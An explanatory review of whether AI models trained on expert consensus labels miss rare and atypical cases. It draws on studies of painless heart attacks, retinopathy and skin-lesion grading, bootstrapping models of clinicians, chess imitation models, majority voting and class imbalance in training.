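# How AI Models Trained on Expert Consensus Handle Rare and Atypical Cases

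## What it means to train a model on expert consensus

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from cases that experts have already judged. Radiologists mark which X-rays show fluid on the lungs, dermatologists name the rash in a photograph, and moderators decide which posts break a platform's rules. Where the experts differ, developers combine their answers into a single consensus label and train the model to reproduce it. They then usually score the model by how often it agrees with another panel of similar experts. Researchers disagree about how well this works for unusual cases, and the question is hard to settle because the experts whose judgments are used as the correct answers may themselves be wrong.

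A heart attack, for example, can occur without chest pain, even though textbooks always list chest pain as a sign and many hospitals call their procedure for suspected heart attacks a chest pain protocol. *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* (de Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that almost 40% of patients in 3,501 heart attacks at a private Brazilian hospital network lacked typical chest pain, and 4.8% had no pain in the chest or upper abdomen at all. In the United States, *Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues, 2000) reported that 33% of 434,877 patients had no chest pain. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 4.8% and 33%, since the Brazilian registry counted atypical chest pain separately and put nearly a third of its patients in that category.

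Heart attack patients without chest pain get less help and die more often. *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration* (Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2022) is a retrospective study of 5,418 calls in Copenhagen about people who turned out to be having a heart attack. The service sent an emergency ambulance to 90% of those recorded with chest pain and to 40% of the rest. In the American data, 23.3% of patients without chest pain died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of those with it. The patients without pain were older and sicker to begin with, but Canto and colleagues still found about twice the odds of death after adjusting for such differences.

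Suppose a developer trains a program to recognise heart attacks, using doctors' diagnoses at admission as the labels. In the American data, only 22.2% of patients without chest pain had a confirmed diagnosis at that point, compared with 50.3% of those with chest pain. Many painless heart attacks would therefore be mislabelled in the training data, and a program that reproduced those labels perfectly would make the same mistakes.

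### How a consensus label is made

The best-known early example is a Google system for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained it on 128,175 photographs of the back of the eye. They paid 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade the photographs, with three to seven graders for each. The main question was whether the patient needed a referral, which meant moderate or worse retinopathy or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina, and the majority answer became the label.

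The model was a neural network, a mathematical function with (in this case) 22 million adjustable numbers. For each photograph, the network produced a score between 0 and 1, and the training procedure compared that score with the label and changed the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeated this many times over the whole collection. The training data contained only the photographs and their grades, with no description of what a haemorrhage looks like.

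The team ran the final test on two sets of new photographs. Eight ophthalmologists graded one set and seven graded the other, without seeing each other's answers, and a photograph counted as diseased if at least half of them said it was. The team had picked these graders from the original pool for their consistency, so some of the experts whose grades trained the system also supplied the answers used to test it. Gulshan and colleagues asked for a further test against a standard that did not come from the same experts.

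A majority label doesn't record how close the vote was. In the larger test set, all eight ophthalmologists agreed on 85.6% of the healthy eyes but only 19.6% of the diseased ones. So for most eyes labeled "needs referral", at least one ophthalmologist had disagreed.

Voting is only one way to get a label. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same group, describes two others. A senior expert can decide the cases on which two colleagues differ, or the experts can discuss each disagreement until they settle on one answer, which is called adjudication. The choice of method affects the labels. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately and then adjudicated them face to face. Their majority vote had caught 88.1% of the moderate or worse disease they agreed on after discussion, and so had missed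 about one case in eight.

The choice of label also affected whether the engineers could detect improvements in their model. Measured against adjudicated labels, giving the model sharper images raised its score for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.930 to 0.986, on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every diseased eye above every healthy one. The same change made no clear difference when they used majority votes, which were too noisy to show the improvement.

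Adjudication is expensive, though, and it still yields an opinion. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a different adjudicator might have chosen differently, and they would count the adjudicator's answer as one more vote. Whichever method produces it, the label becomes the reference standard, which counts as true when someone scores the model. Gulshan and colleagues therefore thought their own system might do worse on findings too subtle for most ophthalmologists to notice.

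### Rare, atypical, ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

People who worry about "unusual cases" often have different things in mind, and the evidence on one says little about the others.

A rare condition can be hard for a model to learn even when it looks exactly as the textbook says, because there are few examples of it. In the skin-disease data used in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), 26 common conditions made up about 80% of cases. Another 199 conditions, some with a single patient each, together made up the other 20% or so.

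An atypical case is often a common disease that lacks its usual signs or shows misleading ones, such as a heart attack without pain. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, reviewed 56 papers and found that definitions varied even between studies of the same disease. They propose sorting a patient's signs by what they suggest to a doctor. If the only sign of a heart attack is sudden fluid in the lungs, it still suggests a heart problem. If the only sign is a sore throat, it hardly does, and a stroke with only psychiatric symptoms suggests a different illness altogether. Nearly all the papers linked atypical cases to missed or late diagnoses, but the review included only papers that had examined that link, so the count is weak evidence of the link's strength. Their suggestion to measure atypicality as the gap between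 the patient and the doctor's mental picture of the disease is more useful here. On that view, a case is atypical relative to a doctor's expectations, and doctors who trained in the same way will tend to share those expectations.

An atypical case can still have a clear answer. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused at the lower end, and a clinician can see it plainly on a scan. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on such images because the right answer is not in doubt.

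In an ambiguous case, the available information does not settle the correct answer for anyone. Elangovan and colleagues examined how three radiologists scored on chest X-rays labelled by five others. When the five were unanimous, the three matched the label about 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, the three matched it 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This low agreement is expected because if three in five radiologists favour an answer, another from the same pool will favour it with a probability of about 0.6, however skilled he or she is. A test full of split votes therefore can't be used to distinguish a good reader from a poor one. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in dermatology, where each expert may list several possible diagnoses. Reducing those lists to one label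 made models look better than they were.

In practice it can be hard to tell whether a case is atypical or ambiguous. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of image classifier on photographs of skin lesions and picked out 190 images that the classifiers consistently got wrong. They showed these to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, along with 80 images that every classifier had got right. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers match no more often than chance and 1 when they match completely. The dermatologists' agreement with the correct diagnosis fell from 0.61 on the easy images to 0.08 on the hard ones. This contrast is somewhat inflated, because no classifier had missed any of the easy images and some of the hard ones were blurred. But the dermatologists' agreement with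 one another fell only to 0.275. The comparison is rough because the two figures use slightly different versions of kappa, but it suggests that the experts agreed on a wrong answer for some of the hard images. That seems to fit a lesion that resembles something else better than an ambiguous one.

Lastly, an input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on 26 skin conditions will give one of those 26 names to any other disease, unless its developers have built in a way to abstain. The retinopathy system was trained to detect only diabetic eye disease, and Gulshan and colleagues warned that it might miss other lesions in the same photograph. Atypical cases are not always out-of-distribution. Tired, sweating, elderly patients without chest pain are common in hospital records, and a model may mistake such a patient for an ordinary case of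 some other illness.

### What a good score can leave out

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader or model detects, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real. In the larger retinopathy test, the panel called 683 of 8,788 photographs diseased. The system, set to avoid false alarms, flagged 767 photographs, including 617 of the panel's 683. Its sensitivity was 617 out of 683, or 90.3%, and its positive predictive value was 617 out of 767, or 80.4%. Both figures take the panel's majority vote as the truth, so if any of the other 150 flagged photographs showed real disease that most of the panel had overlooked, it still counted as a false alarm.

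Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, falls steeply as a disease gets rarer, even if the reader's accuracy stays the same. It equals *mp* / (*mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)), where *m* is the share of people who are ill and *p* is the reader's accuracy, assumed to be the same for ill and healthy people. If *p* is 90% and half the people are ill, 90% of the flags are right. Elangovan and colleagues do the calculation for a disease that affects one person in a hundred. Among 1,000 people, the reader finds 9 of the 10 who are ill but also flags 99 of the 990 who are healthy, so only about 8% of the flags are right. The same calculation applies to a model meant to catch more rare disease.

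Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, has a different weakness in that it can hide consistent failure on a small group of patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in an emergency department are having a heart attack, and 20 of the 100 have no typical signs. A model misses all 20 and is right about everybody else. Its accuracy is 98% and its positive predictive value is 100%. Even its sensitivity, 80%, might seem acceptable, although the model detected none of the atypical heart attacks. A second model that caught 15 of the 20 but made 25 mistakes among the other 980 patients would have a lower accuracy, 97%.

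That assumes the scorer knows about the 20 cases. If the reference standard is a panel's opinion and the panel missed them too, the first model scores 100% and the rival's 15 correct diagnoses count as errors.

### General language models

Developers build the models described above for one task, using one set of labelled cases. General language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get their medical knowledge by first learning to predict text from an enormous collection that no expert panel has voted on. It includes textbooks, research papers and case reports. Doctors tend to write case reports about patients who surprised them, so these reports describe unusual cases more often than a hospital's daily records do.

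Experts then review the model's answers, and their ratings shape how it responds, on top of what it has already absorbed. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* says that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. A later statement, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, describes physicians reviewing example responses for accuracy, among other things. Developers also use expert agreement to evaluate models. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, applies 48,000 scoring criteria based on medical judgement and uses another model to do the marking. OpenAI defended that choice by showing that the marker agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

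It is unclear whether the broader training text helps with atypical patients. That text may include hundreds of descriptions of painless heart attacks, but it includes far more of painful ones. Mayer and colleagues argue that this kind of training biases models so strongly toward typical cases that they miss what an image plainly shows.

### The questions in dispute

Training a model on expert consensus raises three questions. Do such models fail on atypical cases, and do they fail more often than the experts? How could anyone tell, if the experts also supply the answers used to judge the model? When should a model's answer on an atypical case be accepted over the experts' answer?

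Researchers take four broad positions on these questions. Defenders of consensus labels hold that combining several opinions removes individual error, so a model that copies the panel will judge better on average than most of the panel's members. Critics reply that this averaging discards the minority opinion that was right about an unusual case, and that the model then repeats the panel's blind spots. A third group would train models on outcome labels instead of opinions, meaning what a biopsy proved or what later happened to the patient. Others think the argument is out of date, because broad models trained on far more than any panel's votes now outperform experts on rare disease.

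## The case for copying experts: less noise and better average judgement

The claim that a copy of an expert can do better than the expert predates modern AI and grew out of a dispute in psychology about whether clinicians or formulas make better predictions. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study. In a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that the total had grown to 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

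Researchers usually fitted those formulas to outcomes, such as which students later did well. Often, though, nobody has recorded the outcomes, and the only data are the expert's past judgements. Psychologists call a formula fitted to such judgements a bootstrapping model.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their copies

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on judgements that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only 11 scores per patient from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared both the psychologists' ratings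 and the formulas' results with the diagnoses.

The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was modelled on in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg built each formula from a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate in 79%. But the margin was small. The correlation with the true diagnosis (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match) averaged 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. Weights fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46.

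Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which is closer to what developers do when they combine a panel's answers into a consensus label. The average scored 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average scored 0.33, which was still better than the typical psychologist but below the average itself. Goldberg still considered the formula useful, because few clinics can ask 29 people to assess every patient.

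### A rule plus inconsistency

Goldberg attributes this to human inconsistency. A bored or tired clinician may judge the same patient differently on different days. The clinician's judgements therefore reflect a rule, which may be quite a good one, plus lapses that have nothing to do with the patient. A formula fitted to these judgements keeps the rule and drops the lapses, because the lapses follow no pattern in the data.

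Suppose a doctor uses a rule to decide which of 1,000 patients are having heart attacks, and the rule is right for 850 of them. The doctor departs from the rule at random in one case in ten. This spoils 85 of the 850 correct answers and corrects 15 of the 150 wrong ones, so the doctor is right about 780 patients. For any combination of signs, nine in ten of the doctor's past decisions followed the rule, so a model fitted to those decisions will learn the rule, apply it every time and be right about 850 patients. It will be wrong about the remaining 150, including the 15 the doctor got right by accident. If the rule requires chest pain, those 150 will include the patients with painless heart attacks.

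In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of inconsistency "noise", whether it occurs within one judge or between several. Errors that are too high don't make up for errors that are too low. If one defendant gets two years too many and another two years too few, the court has made two mistakes. Such errors add up in practice, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of the book puts it.

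A simple formula also loses the accuracy that comes from reading scores in combination, as when a high score matters only if another is low. Goldberg separated this from the accuracy that came from weighing and adding the scores, which accounted for roughly 0.24 of the typical psychologist's 0.28. Perfect consistency raised that part to 0.31, which more than made up for losing the rest. For the 29 psychologists together, consistency raised the corresponding part only from about 0.29 to 0.33, and the formula lost slightly more than it gained. A modern neural network can also learn combinations, so it can avoid this loss if the training data contain enough examples of them.

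### How much of the gain comes from expertise?

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, doubted that the experts' weights contributed much to the formulas' accuracy. He and a colleague generated 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five data sets. They fixed only the direction of each variable, so that a better exam result, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every variable the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the right answer.

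| Task | Experts | Models of the experts | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, predicted at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An artificial task with coloured shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

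The models beat the experts in every row, but random weights did about as well, and equal weights did better. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining that information. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system. The doctors' overall severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had noted did.

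This somewhat weakens the case for copying an expert's judgement as a whole, since most of the benefit seems to come from consistency. Image models such as Google's retinopathy system also depend more on the experts being right than Goldberg's formulas did. The formulas started with 11 scores that psychologists already thought relevant, while an image model starts with pixels and has to learn from the labels which features matter.

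Later research has mostly confirmed that such copies work. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled the available studies and found that the models outperformed human judgement, more clearly when the right answer was an objective fact. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than their models did (74% correct against 72%). When Goldberg reanalysed the data, correcting for some very skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models beat their loan officers.

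The effect also appears with machine learning. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail hearings in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict whether a judge would release a defendant. They gave it no data on what defendants did afterwards. The judges had more information than the algorithm, since they could see how a defendant behaved in court. Yet the algorithm's predictions, when used as release decisions, were better than the judges' own decisions, which suggests that the extra information did more harm than good.

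### Chess models that outplay their teachers

The best modern example comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in the written records of online games, without telling them the rules or which players were better. Each model learned only from players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. In matches against a chess program, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500.

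This happened only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a model chooses between possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigned to that move. If it gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

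Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its experts, because its expected result is the average of theirs. At a low temperature it acts like a majority vote. Weak players all blunder, but in different ways, so a particular blunder is rarely the most popular move. Lowering the temperature almost to zero raised the weakest model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Much of the improvement came from a small share of positions.

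The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in that group's moves and think this is why. They write that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. If nearly everyone makes the same inferior move, the majority vote picks it too. They add that removing errors in this way doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

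After about the fifteenth move, most chess positions are new, so the training data contain no votes on them and the model has to rely on positions that seem similar. A medical model does much the same with a new patient, so it can mistake an atypical case of one illness for another illness.

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest. A language model trained on their writings answered over 80% of the questions correctly. It could do this because the experts' errors were independent and spread over many wrong answers. About 20 experts gave the right answer to a typical question, and far fewer agreed on any one mistake. A yes-or-no diagnosis has only one wrong answer, so a majority vote helps only if the experts are right more often than not, as in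 the jury theorem from political theory.

Abreu and colleagues point out that a majority vote may fail because non-experts often share misconceptions. They describe a second way for a model to outperform every individual it learns from, which they call skill selection. If lawyers write mostly about law and cryptographers mostly about cryptography, a model can learn each subject from the people who know it. General language models may benefit from this, since specialists in a rare disease presumably write much of the text about it. A panel that votes on every image doesn't get this benefit, because a grader who knows the rare disease still has only one vote.

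Too much imitation can also destroy an advantage that a model already had. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), a paper on training one AI model to copy another, gives the example of a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each decision right 83% of the time and so succeeds in 69% of attempts. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other. As it learns to copy the teacher, its success rate climbs to 82% because its weaker decision improves, then falls to the teacher's 69% as its stronger one gets worse. The paper's experiments used simulated household tasks. If the same thing happens in medicine, a general model that was better than doctors at spotting some unusual illness could lose that skill by learning to answer as they do.

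### The broken leg

Meehl favoured formulas, but he also gave the best-known example of when to ignore one. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. Its designers could hardly have included a variable for broken legs, because too few people in the data had one. In atypical patients, too, one unusual fact can change what all the others mean.

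Dawes, David Faust and Meehl replied in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to correct a formula find too many exceptions and end up less accurate. If a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten, a person who overrules it at random will be wrong nine times in ten. To improve on the formula, a person has to pick out cases in which it is wrong more than half the time.

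People may overrule formulas partly because a formula's mistakes can look foolish. Dawes recalled that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor had stopped using a formula for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors. Neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better than the formula.

Those early comparisons don't quite settle the matter, because many of them gave the clinician and the formula the same information. Goldberg's psychologists saw only 11 scores, so they could not have learned of a broken leg. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides a fairer test. It examines bail judges in a large American city who received an algorithm's recommendation, had information about the defendant that the algorithm lacked, and could overrule it. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random,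 the researchers could estimate how well the algorithm would have done alone while releasing the same share of defendants.

When the judges overruled the algorithm, they raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did worse than a coin toss would have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to some facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

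The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they probably made better use of information that wasn't in the file. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues also built models of the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done. The skilled judges did better than these models, and the weaker judges did worse. Some people can evidently recognise when an unusual fact justifies overruling the algorithm, but most of those who think they can are mistaken.

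Evidence from other fields mostly supports the same conclusion. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation made worse hires, and a study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. These are averages over all the exceptions people made, so a clear and decisive fact, such as an unexpected blood test result, may still be a good reason to overturn a prediction.

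### Errors that experts share

Defenders of copying have long conceded that it preserves mistakes the experts share. Goldberg quoted a 1965 warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a model of their judgements will weigh it wrongly too. Critics have to concede that many errors are not shared, and that a model free of those errors can beat most experts on most patients. Five doctors who each miss one heart attack in ten through inattention will rarely all miss the same one. But if all five learned that heart attacks cause chest pain, they may all miss the same painless one, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the patient is well.

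Collecting more opinions does not solve this. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for training labels, proves that methods which treat annotators as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the annotators share a lasting bias. Under some conditions, rechecking the same label can't reveal the mistake, but obtaining a new label may. The paper's own method accounts for shared bias, but it reduced the expected loss from bad decisions by only 4.65% on average compared with a simpler alternative. *REALM* (2026) gives more weight to reliable annotators by estimating each one's skill from the pattern of their labels. It treats errors as random guesses, so annotators who all make the same mistake could appear skilled.

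Some inconsistency among experts can even be useful. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) uses a theoretical model to show that algorithms can remove the human biases in their training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise the algorithms preserve the biases or make them worse. For example, an algorithm can learn from hiring records how well the people whom managers normally reject would perform only if managers occasionally hire some of them.

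## The case that consensus training loses the atypical case

A vote that removes individual experts' mistakes can also remove a correct answer that only a few experts gave. Critics of consensus labels argue that later steps in training and using a model make this loss worse. Their arguments vary considerably in strength, and the best known is probably the weakest as stated.

### When most experts are wrong

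In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries whose members each answer a yes-or-no question independently, with the same chance *p* of being right. A majority vote is more likely to be right than a single member if *p* is above one half, and less likely if *p* is below it. In both cases, each additional pair of members widens the difference.

If five doctors are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the probability that a majority is right is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. This is 94% for an ordinary case that each doctor gets right 80% of the time, and 16% for a deceptive case that each gets right only 30% of the time. With nine doctors, the figures are 98% and 10%.

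Suppose that 950 of 1,000 cases are ordinary and 50 are deceptive. On average, a single doctor diagnoses 775 of the 1,000 correctly, and the panel of five diagnoses 903 correctly. But the doctor gets 15 of the deceptive cases right, and the panel gets only 8. The rise in overall accuracy would hide this loss, a problem researchers call hidden stratification.

Studies of doctors suggest that pooling their diagnoses improves accuracy on average. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined the separate diagnoses of two to nine physicians on online cases. Pairs were more accurate than individual physicians, and larger groups did better still. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, simulated groups using answers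 from 260 British general practitioners who diagnosed nine written cases and another 30 who examined actors playing patients. The most common diagnosis in a group was right more often than the average doctor, but pooling did not help with every patient. Because general practitioners can choose among many diagnoses, the right one may win with less than half the votes, which is impossible in a yes-or-no vote.

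Confidence and experience do not seem to reliably identify the doctor who is right about a deceptive case. In tests by Blanchard and colleagues, following the most confident doctor helped only slightly with the written cases and not at all with the actors, and following the most senior doctor usually lowered accuracy.

A panel can do badly on selected cases, such as the skin images that every network in the study by Cino and colleagues misclassified. The six dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis on 152 of these images, and it was correct for 45 (29.6%), compared with 66.2% for the easy images. Fourteen of the 152 showed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and the majority diagnosis was wrong for all of them. If a developer had used these votes as labels, all 14 would have been mislabeled in the training data. Voting doesn't explain why the networks failed, however. Biopsies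 had confirmed 245 of the 254 hard-image labels that the researchers could trace, so the networks had mostly correct labels to learn from.

### What the winning label leaves out

A three-to-two vote and a five-to-nothing vote produce the same label, so the label doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which for one case is −Σ *p* log *q*, summed over the possible answers, where *p* is the share of the target that belongs to an answer and *q* is the probability the network gives it. The sum is smallest when *q* equals *p* for every answer. A three-to-two case therefore trains the network to give the majority answer a probability of 60% if the target is the vote itself, but 100% if the target is the winning label.

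A network trained on majority labels can recover a little of the experts' disagreement, because it is trained on many similar cases and some panels will have voted the other way. Suppose that one expert in five recognises an unusual sign of heart attack, and that a different panel of five votes on each patient who has it. A network trained on vote shares will learn to give such patients a 20% chance of a heart attack. Only about 6% of the panels will have a majority for "heart attack", so a network trained on winning labels will learn 6%. With nine experts on each panel, it will learn 2%. Larger panels produce better labels for ordinary patients, but those labels preserve less of the minority opinion.

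Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained the same small classifiers both ways on three non-medical datasets: sentence pairs judged for whether one follows from the other, requests judged for politeness, and photographs of objects and animals. Training on vote shares brought the models' probabilities about 32% closer to the human answers, by a standard measure of distance. The models were also more uncertain where people disagreed. On the sentence pairs, which had 100 judgements each, the correlation between human and model uncertainty rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on that task and hardly changed on the other two.

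An earlier experiment suggests that vote shares may also help with unfamiliar inputs. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers trained on the full range of human answers performed better on test images increasingly unlike the training data.

Most medical data sets have only a few grades per image, and a two-to-one vote is a poor estimate of what the whole profession thinks. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares two ways of training a network on so few votes. Showing the network the individual votes in turn worked better than giving it the vote share as a single target, though the two methods did equally well when there were plenty of votes. Developers who have kept the separate grades can therefore use them with little extra effort, but many data sets keep only the winning grade.

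Checking a model's confidence against winning labels can also give misleading results. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made an artificial data set in which 70% of annotators gave one answer to a whole group of cases and 30% gave another, so every case in the group had the same winning label. They then adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how confident it is, until its confidence fitted the winning labels. Its calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against those labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against individual annotators' answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, they show that the error against individual answers grows with the amount of disagreement. They found a simple remedy, which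 is to calibrate against one randomly chosen annotator's answer per case. Their tests on skin images used simulated annotators, so the size of the benefit with real dermatologists is uncertain.

Medical researchers have known for years that disagreement among doctors is informative. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) used individual doctors' grades of retinal photographs to predict which patients doctors would disagree about, so that those patients could get a second opinion. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) kept part of the disagreement by adding up three dermatologists' ranked lists of possible diagnoses. But it also excluded every case that most of its dermatologists called undiagnosable. This is reasonable when nobody knows the answer, but it means the model never trains on the cases experts found hardest.

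Keeping the experts' individual votes, rather than only the majority label, helps only if someone dissented. If all five doctors on a panel miss a painless heart attack, the vote share is as wrong as the majority label. Even when experts disagree, a 20% vote share measures how many of them chose a diagnosis, which may be far from the patient's actual risk.

### Does the average patient dominate training?

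A network learns by reducing its average error over all the patients in the data, so a condition that affects one patient in a hundred makes up a hundredth of that average. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) argues that this biases medical AI against rare cases even when the labels are correct. It describes a healthy 23-year-old woman whose lungs failed after she took the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. Her doctors suspected a very rare drug reaction. The hospital's AI warning system, trained mainly on lung failure caused by infection and injury, never issued an alert.

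In their mathematical argument, Azhir and colleagues divide patients into a share π with the rare form of an illness and a share 1 − π with the common form. Each training step calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the network's numbers that would reduce its error fastest. They state that the rare group contributes at most π/(1 − π) times as much to the gradient as the common group. If π is 1%, that limit is 1/99. As π approaches zero, the finished model approaches one trained without any rare patients. They call the result a "majority-phenotype machine", a phenotype being the observable form of an illness.

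The bound holds only if a rare patient's gradient is, on average, no larger than a common patient's. That may be roughly right at the start of training, when the network is wrong about everybody, but not once it has learned the common cases. With cross-entropy, the size of a patient's gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is 1 minus the probability the network gives that answer. Suppose that probability is 99.9% for common patients and 10% for rare ones. If 1% of patients are rare, the common group contributes 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001, to the total, and the rare group contributes 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009, which is about nine times as much.

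Whether training gets that far depends partly on the procedure. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified problem in which plain gradient descent, the most basic training method, multiplies the remaining error on each class by 1 − απ per step, where α is the step size and π is the class's share of the data. If α is 1, ten steps remove 99.9% of the error on a class that makes up half the data, but only 1% of the error on a class that makes up a thousandth of it. Adam, a widely used alternative, roughly divides each adjustment by the size of the gradient, so the class's frequency largely cancels out.

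Kunstner and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 artificial classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the small classes, while Adam made progress on both groups. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that a newer method, Muon, learns rare classes more evenly than Adam does. So the suppression that Azhir and colleagues describe occurs under some training methods and is much weaker under others. But Kunstner and colleagues measured how well the models fitted their training data, and a model can fit a rare case without recognising a similar new patient.

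### Memorising the rare patient

Machine-learning courses have traditionally taught that memorisation, the usual word for fitting a single odd example, is a fault. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that it is necessary on realistic data. On Feldman's definition, a network has memorised an example's label if it gives that label when the example is in the training data but probably wouldn't if the example were removed.

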